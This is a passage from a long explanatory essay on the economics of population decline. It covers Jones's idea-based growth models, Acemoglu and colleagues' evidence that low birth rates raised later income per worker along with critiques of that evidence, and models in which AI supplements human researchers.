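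Jones assumes a rate of population decline in the first half of the paper, then adds parents who divide their time between work and raising children. These parents care about their descendants but ignore the ideas their children might give to everyone else, so they have fewer children than would be best for the population as a whole.

Jones compares what parents choose with an ideal policy, one that maximises the welfare of a whole family line, counting both how much its members consume and how many there are. He assumes that parents left to themselves spend an eighth of their time on children and that the population shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year. Under the ideal policy, they would spend 46 per cent of their time on children. The population would then grow by 1.16 per cent a year and income by 0.43 per cent a year, indefinitely, an outcome Jones calls the Expanding Cosmos. Few parents would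 want to spend nearly half their time on children, so the model is more useful for its general pattern of results than for its exact numbers.

The surprise is that even the ideal policy leads to the Empty Planet if a society adopts it too late. Jones tracks a quantity he calls knowledge per person,

x = A^β / N^λ

which rises as technology advances and as the population shrinks. With α set to 1, the growth rate of technology is 1/x, so an x of 100 means growth of 1 per cent a year. In a shrinking population x rises every year and growth slows.

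The ideal policy encourages births because more people find more ideas. When x is very high, those ideas add almost nothing to what people already know, so the policy encourages births less. Jones's threshold is an x of about 1,020, where technology grows by only 0.1 per cent a year. Beyond it, the population at first still grows under the ideal policy, but too slowly to offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Technology grows ever more slowly, and the ideal rate of population growth falls too. That rate turns negative at an x of about 1,600, after which income rises by only another 31 per cent before it stagnates.

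Even after a long delay, growth in the model would restart if parents had more children than the policy prescribes, although Jones told the Stanford Graduate School of Business, "If you wait too long to do that policy, it doesn't work." The policy prescribes decline because, by its measure of welfare, more children are no longer worth the time they take.

The deadline is also distant. On Jones's numbers, an economy whose technology grows by 1 per cent a year today and whose population shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year would reach the threshold after about 240 years, with 30 per cent of its present population.

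Whether there is a deadline depends on people's preferences. Jones assumes that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. If the benefit of extra consumption fades somewhat faster, the Expanding Cosmos disappears and the ideal policy leads to the Empty Planet whenever it starts, unless ideas matter much more to the economy than current estimates imply. Economists also disagree about how to count people who would exist under one policy but not another, so other definitions of the ideal policy give different results. The policy trap is therefore much more speculative than the ceiling, whose arithmetic doesn't depend on these assumptions.

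### Education in place of numbers

Many of Jones's critics emphasize people's knowledge rather than their number. In a column for RIETI, a Japanese research institute, the economist David Bloom and two co-authors reply that innovation depends on human capital, meaning knowledge and skills, as well as on population size. They cite the economist Oded Galor's argument that since the nineteenth century falling fertility has let parents and governments invest more in each child, while incomes have risen 14-fold. But world population also grew several times over in that period, so although the history shows that smaller families are compatible with rapid growth, it provides hardly any evidence about a shrinking world population.

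The most optimistic result comes from the economist Holger Strulik's *Long-Run Economic Growth Despite Population Decline* (2024). According to *Depopulation Fears Are Overblown* (2026), an essay that welcomes his findings, Strulik replaces the number of people in the equation for producing new ideas with their human capital. In his model, parents spend more on educating each child as families get smaller. Income per person can still grow by nearly 2 per cent a year, about the American average for the twentieth century, while the population shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year. Strulik chose the model's numbers to match American trends in fertility, education and income over that century.

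Suppose that output and the supply of ideas both depend on the number of people multiplied by human capital per person, with β at 3 and λ at 1. A rough calculation then shows that for income per person to grow by 2 per cent a year while the population shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year, human capital per person has to grow by about 1.6 per cent a year, doubling every 43 years.

Growth cannot rely for long on people spending more years in school. Americans averaged about 13 years of schooling by the end of the twentieth century, and doubling that would keep people in class for 26 years. In Strulik's model, however, the value of what people know can keep rising even if they study for about as long as before. The essay notes that a medical degree teaches more than it did fifty years ago because there is more medicine to learn. It adds that growth continues in the model even if additional education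 brings diminishing returns.

Jones doubts that improvement of this kind can go on for ever, as he does in his account of US growth. In a footnote, he supposes that people who spend a fixed time learning add to their human capital, h, in proportion to h^ψ. Human capital then levels off if ψ (psi) is below 1, grows exponentially at a steady rate if ψ is exactly 1, and grows explosively if ψ is above 1. Jones says that studies of individual workers have found no evidence that ψ is exactly 1.

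His footnote leaves the question open because h depends there only on itself, while a medical student also learns from other people's discoveries. But researchers were already benefiting from better textbooks and more advanced courses throughout the decades in which research productivity fell. The estimates of β come from those decades and are based roughly on the number of researchers, without adjusting for what each of them knows, so they already include much of the benefit of better teaching. For education to sustain growth, its content would have to improve faster than it has so far, or its quantity would have to keep rising. A growing body of knowledge also takes longer to master, which is one reason why doctors specialise.

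Other models with education give mixed results. *Endogenous Depopulation and Economic Growth* (2025) finds that investment in human capital can sustain growth in a shrinking population, but only under certain conditions. In *Human Capital-based Growth with Depopulation and Class-size Effects*, Bucci, Carbonari and colleagues (2024) find that the outcome depends partly on class size. Slower population growth raises long-run income growth if smaller classes improve learning enough, and lowers it otherwise. Yi and Zhou, at Peking University, include both education and research in their model, but the population still ages and growth suffers because parents ignore the benefit their children bring to others.

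Strulik, Prettner and Prskawetz used an earlier model to make the more modest claim that education improves growth prospects in the medium run. This is easier to accept, since many countries can still educate their children much better.

*Does human capital compensate for population decline?* provides some direct evidence that education partly makes up for lower fertility across a large set of countries. The effect is weaker among countries whose populations are already shrinking, and in many of the paper's tests it is too small to distinguish from zero.

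### When knowledge decays

The claim that income never falls depends on people keeping what they know. Jones notes that if knowledge decays at a constant rate, a shrinking population eventually gets poorer. Suppose β is 0, people forget 0.1 per cent of technology a year, and new discoveries initially make technology grow by 1 per cent a year after those losses. If the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year, discoveries fall below losses after about 240 years. Income peaks then at slightly more than twice today's level and declines slowly, returning to today's level about 1,100 years from now, when some 140,000 people are left.

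Decay also removes the advantage of a constant population. With β at 3 and the same rate of forgetting, income in a constant population stops rising at about 2.2 times today's level, because new discoveries then only replace the knowledge people lose.

Kremer thought that the loss of knowledge might explain what happened in Tasmania but was unlikely to matter much for the world as a whole. Jones similarly suggests that modern ways of storing knowledge may keep working. A library can preserve a description of how to make a computer chip, but making one also takes people who have practised each step. Henrich's model of skill loss suggests that maintaining a difficult skill takes hundreds or thousands of learners. A modern economy has a vast number of such skills, so it could start to lose some while its population was still in the hundreds of millions. Nobody has estimated how many people a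 whole economy would need to maintain its skills.

### When some groups keep growing

Projecting a constant rate of decline also means assuming that everyone's descendants will have small families. Jones cites Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews, who averaged more than seven children per woman in recent decades and so make up a disproportionate share of the country's schoolchildren. Groups like this could eventually reverse a decline if they pass on a tendency to have large families, whether through culture or genes.

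Suppose that 1 per cent of a population belongs to a group that grows by 2 per cent a year, while the rest of the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year. The total falls for about 130 years, to 40 per cent of its starting size, and then begins to grow. The survivors keep the old technology, so progress picks up again from the level it had reached.

For this to happen, the group's children have to stay in it and keep having large families for more than a century. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that fertility is falling almost everywhere, which is a reason to doubt that they will. A growing group also adds to technology only if enough of its members learn and work in fields where they can find new ideas.

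Jones mentions two other ways to avoid this outcome. Medicine might reduce the death rate to almost zero, in which case the population would grow even with very low fertility, or artificial intelligence might find enough ideas to make up for the decline in population.

### More capital and land for each person

A shrinking population leaves more houses, roads and machines for each survivor. In Sasaki and Hoshida's 2017 growth model, this effect raises income for ever, even though technological progress stops. Jones explains that their result depends on machines that never wear out. Capital per person can keep rising only if the population shrinks faster than capital wears out. Populations shrink by perhaps 1 per cent a year at most, while capital wears out at 3 to 5 per cent a year or more, so in practice capital per person settles at a constant level.

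That level is still higher than it would be in a growing population, which has to keep building schools and houses for newcomers. *Depopulation Fears Are Overblown* cites calculations for the United Kingdom in which each worker could consume 5.5 per cent more if population growth fell from 1 per cent a year to zero, and 11 per cent more if the population instead shrank by 1 per cent a year. These changes would permanently raise the level of consumption but not its growth rate.

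The loss of ideas eventually outweighs the gain from additional capital. Suppose β is 3, λ is 1 and technology initially grows by 1 per cent a year. After about fifty years, a population that shrinks by 1 per cent a year has technology 11 per cent behind that of a population that grows by 1 per cent a year. That gap is enough to cancel the gain from additional capital, and it keeps widening.

Having more land and minerals per person may not sustain growth, even though these resources do not wear out as machines do. Jones asks whether a lone Robinson Crusoe who owned the whole Earth would be extremely rich, when she would have far more land than she could farm. He cites a 2019 model by Sasaki in which capital and labour are poor substitutes for each other, so even unlimited capital per worker produces only limited output.

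Eden and Kuruc (2023), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, concluded that a smaller population loses more income per person from having fewer ideas than it gains from sharing natural resources among fewer people. In an earlier version, they estimated that a population 1 per cent smaller has technology 0.2 to 0.6 per cent less productive in the long run, while the gain from sharing resources is about 0.05 per cent. If those figures held for large changes, halving the population would eventually leave income per person 10 to 32 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. The technology estimates come partly from the same studies of research productivity that Jones uses, so they do not confirm his result independently.

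### The benefits of scale

In *After the Spike* (2025), the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue that a large population benefits each of its members in other ways besides producing inventors. Geruso also co-wrote the comparison of warming and ideas by Budolfson and colleagues. One of their reasons is that fixed costs stay the same however many people share them. Other people who want the same thing as you help to pay for it, and without them it might not exist.

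Suppose a drug for a rare disease costs $1 billion to develop and one person in 100,000 has the disease. In a world of 8 billion people, 80,000 patients could share the cost at $12,500 each. In a world of 2 billion, there would be 20,000 patients, and each would have to pay $50,000. If they could not afford it, no company would develop the drug. Bus routes, specialist hospitals and films in minor languages also need enough people to share their fixed costs.

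Fixed costs also affect research. In Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, people choose between research and other work, and research pays only if enough customers will buy the result, so nobody does research if the population is too small. Jones instead assumes that everyone can find ideas while they work, which leads to a more optimistic prediction for small populations.

Scale could therefore make a shrinking population poorer even without any loss of knowledge, because fewer people would share the cost of the same railways, water pipes and chip factories. Kuruc cites Spears and Geruso, along with Jones, for the view that shrinking populations are likely to be poorer per person as well as in total. The size of the effect depends on how much of what people buy has high fixed costs. A haircut takes as much work in a small country as in a large one. Trade also lets small countries buy drugs and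 chips that companies develop for the whole world, so a smaller world market matters far more for these products than a smaller national population.

Spears and Geruso do not call for endless growth. They want the world's population to level off instead of shrinking generation after generation.

### The case for fewer people

People who welcome a smaller population can find support in Jones's own model, in which nobody becomes poorer and final incomes are well above today's. The benefits of decline come early, and most of the lost income would have gone to people living centuries from now. Drawing on the experience of countries with shrinking populations, Lianos and Pseiridis argue in *Declining population and GDP growth* that decline can reduce unemployment and raise wages and output per person.

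*Depopulation Fears Are Overblown* adds that a country with a shrinking population saves on infrastructure, which costs about 1.68 per cent of a country's output for each 1 per cent of annual population growth. The essay also cites the demographers Ronald Lee and Andrew Mason, who studied how people of different ages earn and consume. Across 17 high-income countries, Lee and Mason found that consumption per person was highest when the population shrank slightly.

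Such calculations take the pace of technological progress as given. They are a good guide for a single country, which can keep using ideas from abroad, but they leave out the effect that worries Jones. If all countries shrink together, none can rely on the others to supply the ideas.

The idea equation provides a better argument for a smaller population. If λ is below 1, researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work, so the same number of people produces more ideas when their lives are spread over a longer period. With λ at 3/4, a population half the size that lasted twice as long would do about 19 per cent more useful research in total. Technology would advance more slowly each century, but it would be more advanced by the time any given number of people had lived.

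This argument favours a small population only if it stops shrinking and lasts, because the advantage comes from the additional centuries of research. Birth rates would therefore have to return to replacement at some point, and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick see nothing in an economy that would cause this.

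## What low birth rates have done to modern economies

Jones's Empty Planet result describes centuries of population decline. Birth rates have already been falling for about seventy years, long enough to compare how places with high and low birth rates have fared. In *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026) found that countries and local labour markets in the United States with lower birth rates later had higher income per worker, the opposite of what most economists expected.

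### Birth rates and later income

Acemoglu and colleagues measured the birth rate as births per 100 people per year. The worldwide rate fell from 3.78 in 1950 to 1.71 in 2025. One fewer birth per 100 people lowers annual population growth by 1 percentage point if deaths and migration stay the same. For income, they used gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, divided by the number of people aged 20 to 70. They call this GDP per worker, although many people of those ages have no job.

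Acemoglu and colleagues compared birth rates in 1950 with economic growth from 1970 to 2020 in 107 countries, allowing for each country's income and its numbers of younger and older adults in 1970. They used birth rates from 20 years earlier because a baby born in 1950 starts work around 1970. Comparing income with the growth of the workforce would be misleading, because migrants move to prosperous places and people in rich countries live longer.

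Where the birth rate was 1 percentage point lower, GDP per worker was about 25 per cent higher 40 years after the births and 34 per cent higher after 60. MIT's *Why falling birth rates haven’t slowed economic growth* (2026) gives these gains as 22 and 29 per cent, but those figures are in log points, which match percentages only for small changes. In 1950 the US birth rate was 1.6 points below Mexico's, which by the paper's main estimate accounts for about three-quarters of the gap in annual growth between the two countries after 1970.

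The timing supports a link through the workforce, because countries with low birth rates did not grow faster until the smaller generations reached working age. If these countries had been growing faster for some other reason, the difference would probably have appeared sooner. But when Acemoglu and colleagues added birth rates from 1930 and 1940, growth differed before those generations started work. They suspect that the old registers missed many births, especially in countries with high birth rates.

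They found no sign that low birth rates reduced total GDP, but this result is very imprecise. For 1970 to 2020, they estimate that a birth rate 1 point lower went with total GDP about 2 per cent lower, with a margin of error from about 25 per cent lower to 29 per cent higher. The economics blogger Noah Smith objects that they should have written that they could not find a negative effect, rather than that there was none. Their estimate from two 25-year periods is more precise and suggests that total GDP was higher where birth rates were lower, but it is not clearly different from zero after they allow for differences between world regions.

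Across 722 commuting zones in the United States (areas where most residents both live and work), a birth rate 1 point lower in 1940 went with wages about 16 per cent higher in 2020, after adjusting for changes in workers' age, sex, race and education. The effect is smaller than between countries, probably because low birth rates did not last as long in any one zone. Fifty years after the births, the workforce was only about 7 per cent smaller, compared with roughly 15 per cent for countries.

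### How a shortage of workers can raise output

Acemoglu and colleagues think businesses respond to a shortage of young workers by using machines instead. Suppose a fruit-picking machine costs $90,000 a year and does the work of three people. If pickers earn $25,000 a year, hiring three costs $75,000, which is less than the machine. If pickers become scarce and their pay rises to $35,000, hiring three costs $105,000 and the machine is cheaper.

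The idea is older than the worry about low birth rates. John Hicks argued in 1932 that the prices of labour and materials influence what people invent. In 1962 H. J. Habakkuk argued that Americans adopted labour-saving machinery faster than the British in the nineteenth century because labour was scarce in America, and Robert Allen later argued that high wages helped to start Britain's industrial revolution. More recent research found that farmers mechanised more when the United States restricted immigration by Mexican farm workers. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found in earlier work that countries with ageing workforces adopted robots sooner.

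Boserup also thought that need drove invention, but in her account the need came from a growing population rather than a shrinking one, because farmers had to get more food from crowded land. Both accounts can be right, because crowding encourages people to save land and a shortage of workers encourages them to save labour.

For total output to rise, the gain from new machines has to exceed the loss of workers. In the paper's model, a fall of 1 per cent in the number of young workers changes GDP by

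(young workers' share of income) × (p/q − 1) per cent

Here p measures how sharply an increase in automation reduces what an additional young worker adds to output, and q measures how quickly the gains from further automation diminish. Suppose young workers receive 40 per cent of income. If p is zero, technology does not respond and GDP falls by 0.4 per cent. If p equals q, GDP stays the same. If p is twice q, GDP rises by 0.4 per cent.

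In the model, inventors receive only part of the benefit of their inventions, so they develop too little technology. A country may therefore adopt some machines only when workers are scarce, even though those machines would have raised its output anyway. The shortage brings technology closer to the best level.

The same theory predicts less invention when technology makes workers more useful instead of replacing them, which corresponds to a negative p. Suppose a company could spend $10 million developing a better hand tool and earn $100 from each worker who used it. With 200,000 workers in the trade it would earn $20 million, but with 80,000 it would earn only $8 million and would not develop the tool. Smith similarly argues that a smaller population buys fewer of the goods that machines make. He cites a study by Acemoglu and Joshua Linn that found population growth increased innovation in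 medicines.

### Productivity and patents

If low birth rates left total GDP unchanged, something must have made up for the missing workers. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that a 15 per cent smaller workforce would by itself reduce GDP by about 9 per cent. Over the 30 years after the smaller generation started work, total factor productivity rose about 16 per cent more in countries whose birth rate had been 1 point lower, which was more than enough to offset the loss.

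The rise in productivity is weaker support for the explanation than it seems. Economists calculate total factor productivity by subtracting the contributions of labour and capital from GDP growth. If labour falls while GDP and capital do not, calculated productivity must rise, whatever the reason GDP held up. The estimates for 60 US industries are in the same direction but are too imprecise to rule out chance.

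Exports and patents are more independent evidence. Countries with lower birth rates came to export a larger share of high-tech goods. Acemoglu and colleagues also counted patents in three groups: labour-intensive industries, information and communications technology, and automation, which they identified by wording that resembles descriptions of the tasks people do at work. Between 1990 and 2010, the share of patents in each group rose more where birth rates had been lower. Only the result for information and communications technology is clearly distinguishable from zero, and not all such inventions save labour.

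Because these figures are shares, they are evidence of what inventors worked on but don't measure how much they invented. A country could move towards automation while producing fewer inventions in total.

Acemoglu and colleagues also tested other explanations. Women's employment did not rise more in places with lower birth rates. Across countries, schooling rose less where birth rates had been lower, which counts against the argument that smaller families compensate by educating each child better. That comparison may partly reflect countries with high birth rates catching up from very low levels of schooling. In US commuting zones, low birth rates were associated with more college degrees, but these account for only about 1.5 of the more than 10 log points by which wages rose.

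Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026), in *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*, give labour scarcity a much smaller role. They simulated the world economy as 17 regions, each of which decides every year whether to adopt the most automated technology available. Replacing the UN's 2017 population projections with its 2024 ones lowered world population in 2100 by 8.9 per cent and world GDP by 10 per cent. Growth in output per worker hardly changed, and nearly all regions made the same decisions about automation. But they set each region's underlying productivity growth in advance, so they did not test whether fewer people have fewer ideas.

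### Soldiers and civilians

Low birth rates make a population both smaller and older. To separate the two effects, Acemoglu and colleagues studied deaths in the Second World War. Civilian deaths reduced populations without changing their age structure much, while military deaths disproportionately removed young men.

Across 31 countries, GDP per person in 1985 was about 9.5 per cent higher for each 1 per cent of the 1935 population that died in military service, and about 3.5 per cent lower for each 1 per cent that died as civilians. The researchers conclude that a shortage of young workers raises productivity and that a smaller population does not. They also cite a study of France by Bergeaud, Chaniot and Malgouyres, in which regions that lost more soldiers in the First World War later produced more labour-saving patents.

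The wartime results are fragile. The effect of military deaths is statistically clear in the full group of 31 countries but not in the 18 with good data on age, while the effect of civilian deaths is clear only in the 18. The calculation controls only for income in 1935, so it leaves out simpler reasons for low income in 1985 in countries that lost many civilians. These countries had often also been occupied and had their cities destroyed, and some, such as Poland, then spent four decades under central planning.

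Countries that lost civilians of all ages became poorer per person, which, taken at face value, supports the older argument about population. Acemoglu and colleagues' explanation is therefore compatible with a benefit from a larger population, but one that the effect of having fewer young workers outweighed.

### Other differences between places

Countries with low birth rates in 1950 also differed from other countries in schooling, cities and government, any of which could have made them grow faster. Smith's main objection is that the estimated benefit of low birth rates shrinks as Acemoglu and colleagues allow for more of these differences. The table gives the estimated gain in GDP per worker (wages for commuting zones), in log points, when the birth rate is 1 point lower. Standard errors are in brackets, and an estimate less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

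| Comparison | Basic controls | All controls | Allowing each place its own trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, 1970–2020 | 23 (11) | 4 (12) | not possible |
| Countries, two 25-year periods | 22 (5) | 11 (6) | 9 (8) |
| Commuting zones, 1960–2020 | 15 (4) | 7 (2) | not possible |
| Commuting zones, two 30-year periods | 11 (2) | 8 (1) | 9 (2) |
| The same, allowing for each zone's mix of industries | 7 (1.5) | 3 (1.2) | 2 (1.7) |

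The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026) describes the findings as robust to education, urbanisation and regional trends. For countries since 1970, this holds only when each control is added separately, which gives estimates of 17 to 21. With all the controls together, the estimate falls to 4. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that so many controls leave too little variation in birth rates to measure their effect. If so, 107 countries are too few to separate the effect of low birth rates from the effects of whatever usually accompanied them. Smith adds that the paper leaves out institutions such as courts and property rights, which Acemoglu has argued for much of his career are the main cause of prosperity.

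The American estimates hold up better, though Smith questions whether migration distorts them. Coastal cities such as Boston and San Francisco had low birth rates in 1940 and fast wage growth later. He suggests that talented people moved there after 1970 from places such as Gary, Indiana, and that research laboratories and software companies followed them. Adjusting wages for education would miss much of this, because a degree is a poor measure of talent. He also points out that a company can patent a robot in Boston and use it in Gary, so a shortage of workers in one city need not raise productivity there in particular.

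The last column of the table allows for each commuting zone's own trend, which would include any gain Boston made by attracting talent at a steady pace. The estimate is still 9, which partly addresses this objection. The result is weaker in the bottom row, where Acemoglu and colleagues also allowed for the industries each zone had at the start of each period and the estimate fell to between 2 and 7. A city's industries in 1990 might reflect an earlier shortage of workers, in which case this control removes some of the true effect. Even so, much of the American result could come from cities that happened to start with the right industries.

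Smith also prefers to measure income per person rather than income per adult aged 20 to 70. Suppose a country of 100 people has 60 in that age range and produces 60 units a year. Later it still has 100 people and produces 60 units, but only 50 people are aged 20 to 70 because more have passed 70. Income per adult in that age range has risen by 20 per cent, while income per person has not changed.

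### Fertility far below replacement

Most of the low birth rates in the historical data were low only compared with others at the time. Fernández-Villaverde, whom Smith quotes, argues that we can learn little from these data about countries where women now have fewer than one child on average. He compares a total fertility rate of 1.56 with one of 0.75, which is close to South Korea's. The figures below are for a constant fertility rate and no migration.

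| Total fertility rate | Size of each generation compared with the last | Population change per year | Population left after a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 | 76% | −0.9% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 37% | −3.35% | 3.5% |

A country of 50 million people would have 20 million after a century at the higher rate and fewer than 2 million at the lower one. Businesses might cope with the first decline by buying more machines. In the second, schools, hospitals and whole towns would close within a lifetime, and firms might see little reason to invest with so few customers. Fernández-Villaverde told the podcast Works in Progress that low fertility has some good effects and is bad mainly when it is very low.

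Acemoglu and colleagues concede that the coming changes lie outside the range of their evidence, especially in China, where the working-age population is projected to fall from a peak of 1 billion to around 300 million in 2100, according to MIT's summary. There are already some signs that the relation between population and economic growth changes once numbers start to fall. According to the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025), Kenny and Yang found that countries with a shrinking prime-working-age population had slower economic growth than the general relation between growth in that population and economic growth would predict.

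### Ageing and new firms

Several studies have found that ageing slows economic growth. Acemoglu (2026) reports in *The Silver Linings Of an Aging World* that by 2035, the number of older people for every 100 of working age will rise from 39 to 50 in Italy and from 21 to almost 34 in China.

Maestas, Mullen and Powell (2023) compared US states between 1980 and 2010. Because people move between states, they used each state's earlier age structure to predict how much its population would age. In Acemoglu and colleagues' reconstruction of these results, a 10 per cent rise in the share of people aged 60 or over reduced growth in GDP per person by about 5.5 per cent over a decade.

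That effect almost vanishes without controls for each state's industries, and it loses statistical significance when Alaska, Hawaii and Washington, DC are excluded. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that so many industry controls may be excessive for 153 observations. But similar controls also reduce their estimate for commuting zones, where they have over 1,400 observations. Both results depend considerably on how one accounts for a place's initial industries.

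Aksoy and colleagues (2019) studied OECD countries, which are mostly rich, from 1970 to 2014. According to Smith, they found that low fertility and slow population growth were associated with slower economic growth. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that such studies usually cover shorter periods than their own and do not focus on differences in birth rates. That focus matters because a population can also age when people live longer or young adults move away.

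Fumio Hayashi (2025) found that among countries that had completed the demographic transition, those with older populations had slower growth in GDP per person. Acemoglu and colleagues' version of the calculation covers 52 such countries between 1990 and 2020. In it, a 10 per cent higher ratio of people aged 50 to 79 to those aged 20 to 49 went with growth about 0.35 percentage points a year slower. The link was weaker when they included countries with high birth rates. Smith reads this as a sign that falling births help countries above replacement fertility and harm those below it.

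Acemoglu and colleagues object that Hayashi compares growth with how old a population is, when he should compare it with how fast the population is ageing. When they made that comparison, the harm to growth disappeared. The right comparison depends on the theory being tested. If a shortage of workers raises the level of income, growth should depend on how fast the population is ageing. But Hayashi argues that young workers do much of the research. If so, a country with few of them would have slower technological progress year after year, as in the idea equation, even if its population had stopped ageing, and the revised comparison could easily miss that effect. Acemoglu and colleagues answer that young workers are more likely to do manual work that machines can take over.

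Slower workforce growth may also reduce the number of new firms. Suppose that 100,000 people work in 5,000 firms of 20 people each and that 8 per cent of the firms close every year. If the workforce is constant, 400 new firms a year are enough to replace them. If it grows by 2 per cent a year and firms stay the same size, the economy needs another 100, so new firms make up 10 per cent of the total instead of 8.

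Acemoglu and colleagues cite several studies of this link. Karahan, Pugsley and Şahin (2024) attribute much of the fall in American start-ups since the late 1970s to slower growth of the labour force. In Peters and Walsh's (2021) model, slower population growth leads to fewer new firms, larger old ones and less competition. Productivity in the model rises at first and growth slows only later, so the harm could be hard to see in a few decades of data. The population's age may matter too. Liang, Wang and Lazear (2018) found that countries with older populations have fewer entrepreneurs, and they suggest that young people there wait longer for senior jobs in which they could learn to run a business.

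### Inventions from abroad

Comparing countries is a reasonable way to look for effects of low birth rates that stay mostly within a country, such as fewer new firms or more machines on farms. It is poorly suited to detecting a shortage of ideas, because a country with few births can still use inventions from elsewhere.

Suppose that new ideas make every country's economy grow by 1 per cent a year, and that falling births worldwide reduce this to 0.5 per cent. One country has especially few births, and its shortage of workers leads businesses to automate, which adds 0.4 percentage points to its growth. It grows by 0.9 per cent a year and the others by 0.5. Comparing the countries would suggest that low birth rates raise growth by 0.4 percentage points, although all of them are growing more slowly than before.

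Acemoglu and colleagues' method has this limitation because it removes whatever all countries have in common in each period. They still write that their results are inconsistent with models in which larger populations drive growth. That conclusion is fair for models in which each country depends on its own inventors, but in Kremer's and Jones's models the relevant population is everyone who shares ideas, which today means most of the world.

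Even if ideas never crossed borders, the loss would be too small to detect in these data. If β is 3, λ is 1 and technology initially grows by 1 per cent a year, then after fifty years a population that shrinks by 1 per cent a year has technology only about 4.5 per cent behind that of a constant population. The standard error of the main country estimate is 11 log points, so the loss would have to be several times larger to be detectable.

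A worldwide shortage of workers could also strengthen the effect that Acemoglu and colleagues describe. Inventors would have more reason to develop labour-saving machines, and could sell each one in more countries. But there would be fewer inventors, and we cannot tell which effect is larger by comparing countries.

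## Whether AI can replace people as a source of ideas

A machine that picks fruit replaces a farm worker, but somebody still has to invent the machine. If artificial intelligence (AI) could also do the inventing, a smaller population would not necessarily produce fewer ideas. The researcher Tom Davidson examined this possibility in a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

### Davidson's feedback loop

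According to Davidson, ideas, output and population raised one another until about 1880, and growth accelerated, as it does in Roodman's model. After the demographic transition, extra output no longer led to more people, and since about 1900 income per person in the leading economies has grown by a fairly steady 2 per cent a year.

AI could restore the loop because output can buy computers. Davidson imagines robots that can do any task a worker can do, but more cheaply. Total labour is then human labour plus AI labour, and a richer economy can build more AI labour.

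| Period | What additional output leads to | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Before about 1880 | More people, who find more ideas | Accelerating |
| Since about 1880 | Richer people, but no more of them | Roughly constant |
| If AI can do all work | More AI, which finds more ideas | Accelerating |

The argument depends on why growth stopped accelerating. Ideas may have become much harder to find in the twentieth century, in which case more researchers, human or AI, might not bring the acceleration back. Davidson tested this in several growth models and found that growth would have kept accelerating, even with ideas as hard to find as they have been, if output had continued to raise population. He still thinks it is reasonable to be unsure.

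He concluded that growth of more than 30 per cent a year by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. He also thought stagnation was highly plausible, because without such AI the number of researchers will grow more slowly as population growth slows.

### People plus AI in the idea equation

With AI included, the idea equation becomes

growth rate of A = α × (N + M)^λ × A^(−β)

Here N is the number of human researchers, and M is the amount of AI research, measured as the number of human researchers needed to do the same work.

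Suppose that, without AI, 1 million researchers would make technology grow by 1 per cent a year, but their number falls by 1 per cent a year. AI initially adds the equivalent of 10,000 researchers. If λ is 1 and β is 3, the growth rate of technology depends on how fast the research done by AI expands.

| AI research | Technology growth after 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
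| None | 0.47% | 0.28% | 0.13% |
| Grows 5% a year | 0.48% | 0.32% | 0.45% |
| Grows 20% a year | 0.95% | 5.3% | 6.1% |

If AI research grows at 5 per cent a year, it takes 78 years to match the research of the remaining humans, and for decades it does little to reduce the slowdown. At 20 per cent, it takes 24 years. Once AI does nearly all the research, the decline in human researchers no longer matters. Technology then grows about a third as fast as AI research, according to the semi-endogenous rule.

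The table holds the growth rate of AI research fixed, but in Davidson's loop that rate rises. Suppose a fully automated economy invests enough of its output to add 10 per cent to its stock of machines each year. If technology doubles, every machine produces twice as much, so the same share of output adds 20 per cent a year. The stock of machines grows faster, and so does AI research, even though each idea is harder to find than the last.

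Land, energy and minerals could slow this down. If they earn a share s of output, growth accelerates only when λ − sβ is above zero, the same condition as in the Malthusian regime but with machines in place of people. With s at 0.05, Kuruc's modern value, the expression is 0.85 and growth accelerates. With s at one-third, it is zero and growth does not accelerate. The modern value could be too low for an economy in which machines did all the work, since such an economy might well spend more than 5 per cent of its income on energy and materials.

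### Weak links

Adding N and M assumes that AI can do every part of a researcher's job. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones accepts that automating intelligence may well make growth accelerate, but he expects weak links to delay most of the gain. A weak link is an essential task that limits output however well the other tasks are done. He points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate.

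Suppose a survey takes ten days, two for calculations and eight for interviews. Even an infinitely fast computer would only cut the time to eight days, so the same team could do at most 25 per cent more surveys.

Economists describe how easily one task can make up for another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is zero, production needs the tasks in fixed proportions. If it is 1 or more, no task is essential. Now suppose that some tasks, which together earn a share c of all income, become infinitely productive while everything else stays the same. Output is then multiplied by

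(1/(1 − c))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of the US economy. If σ is 1/2, unlimited free software would raise GDP by 2 per cent, the figure in Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk on the subject. The table gives the gain for other values of σ.

| Share of income earned by the tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
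| One-third (half of all labour) | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| One-half | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the published version of Jones's essay, which gives a gain of 19 per cent for AI that replaces half of all inputs. That gain matches a σ of 0.2.

The gains depend heavily on σ, and the evidence that it is low is indirect but fairly good. Computers have become vastly more powerful since 2000, yet their share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3 to 3 per cent. If computing could easily substitute for other tasks, businesses would have spent a growing share of their income on it. The software calculation, however, covers only what software already does. Software that took over tasks from people would remove weak links, and estimating the gains from that would require a different model.

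### Fitting the model to US data

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) presents a model in which either a person or a machine can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. The two cost the same when a firm switches to a machine, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving faster than people do.

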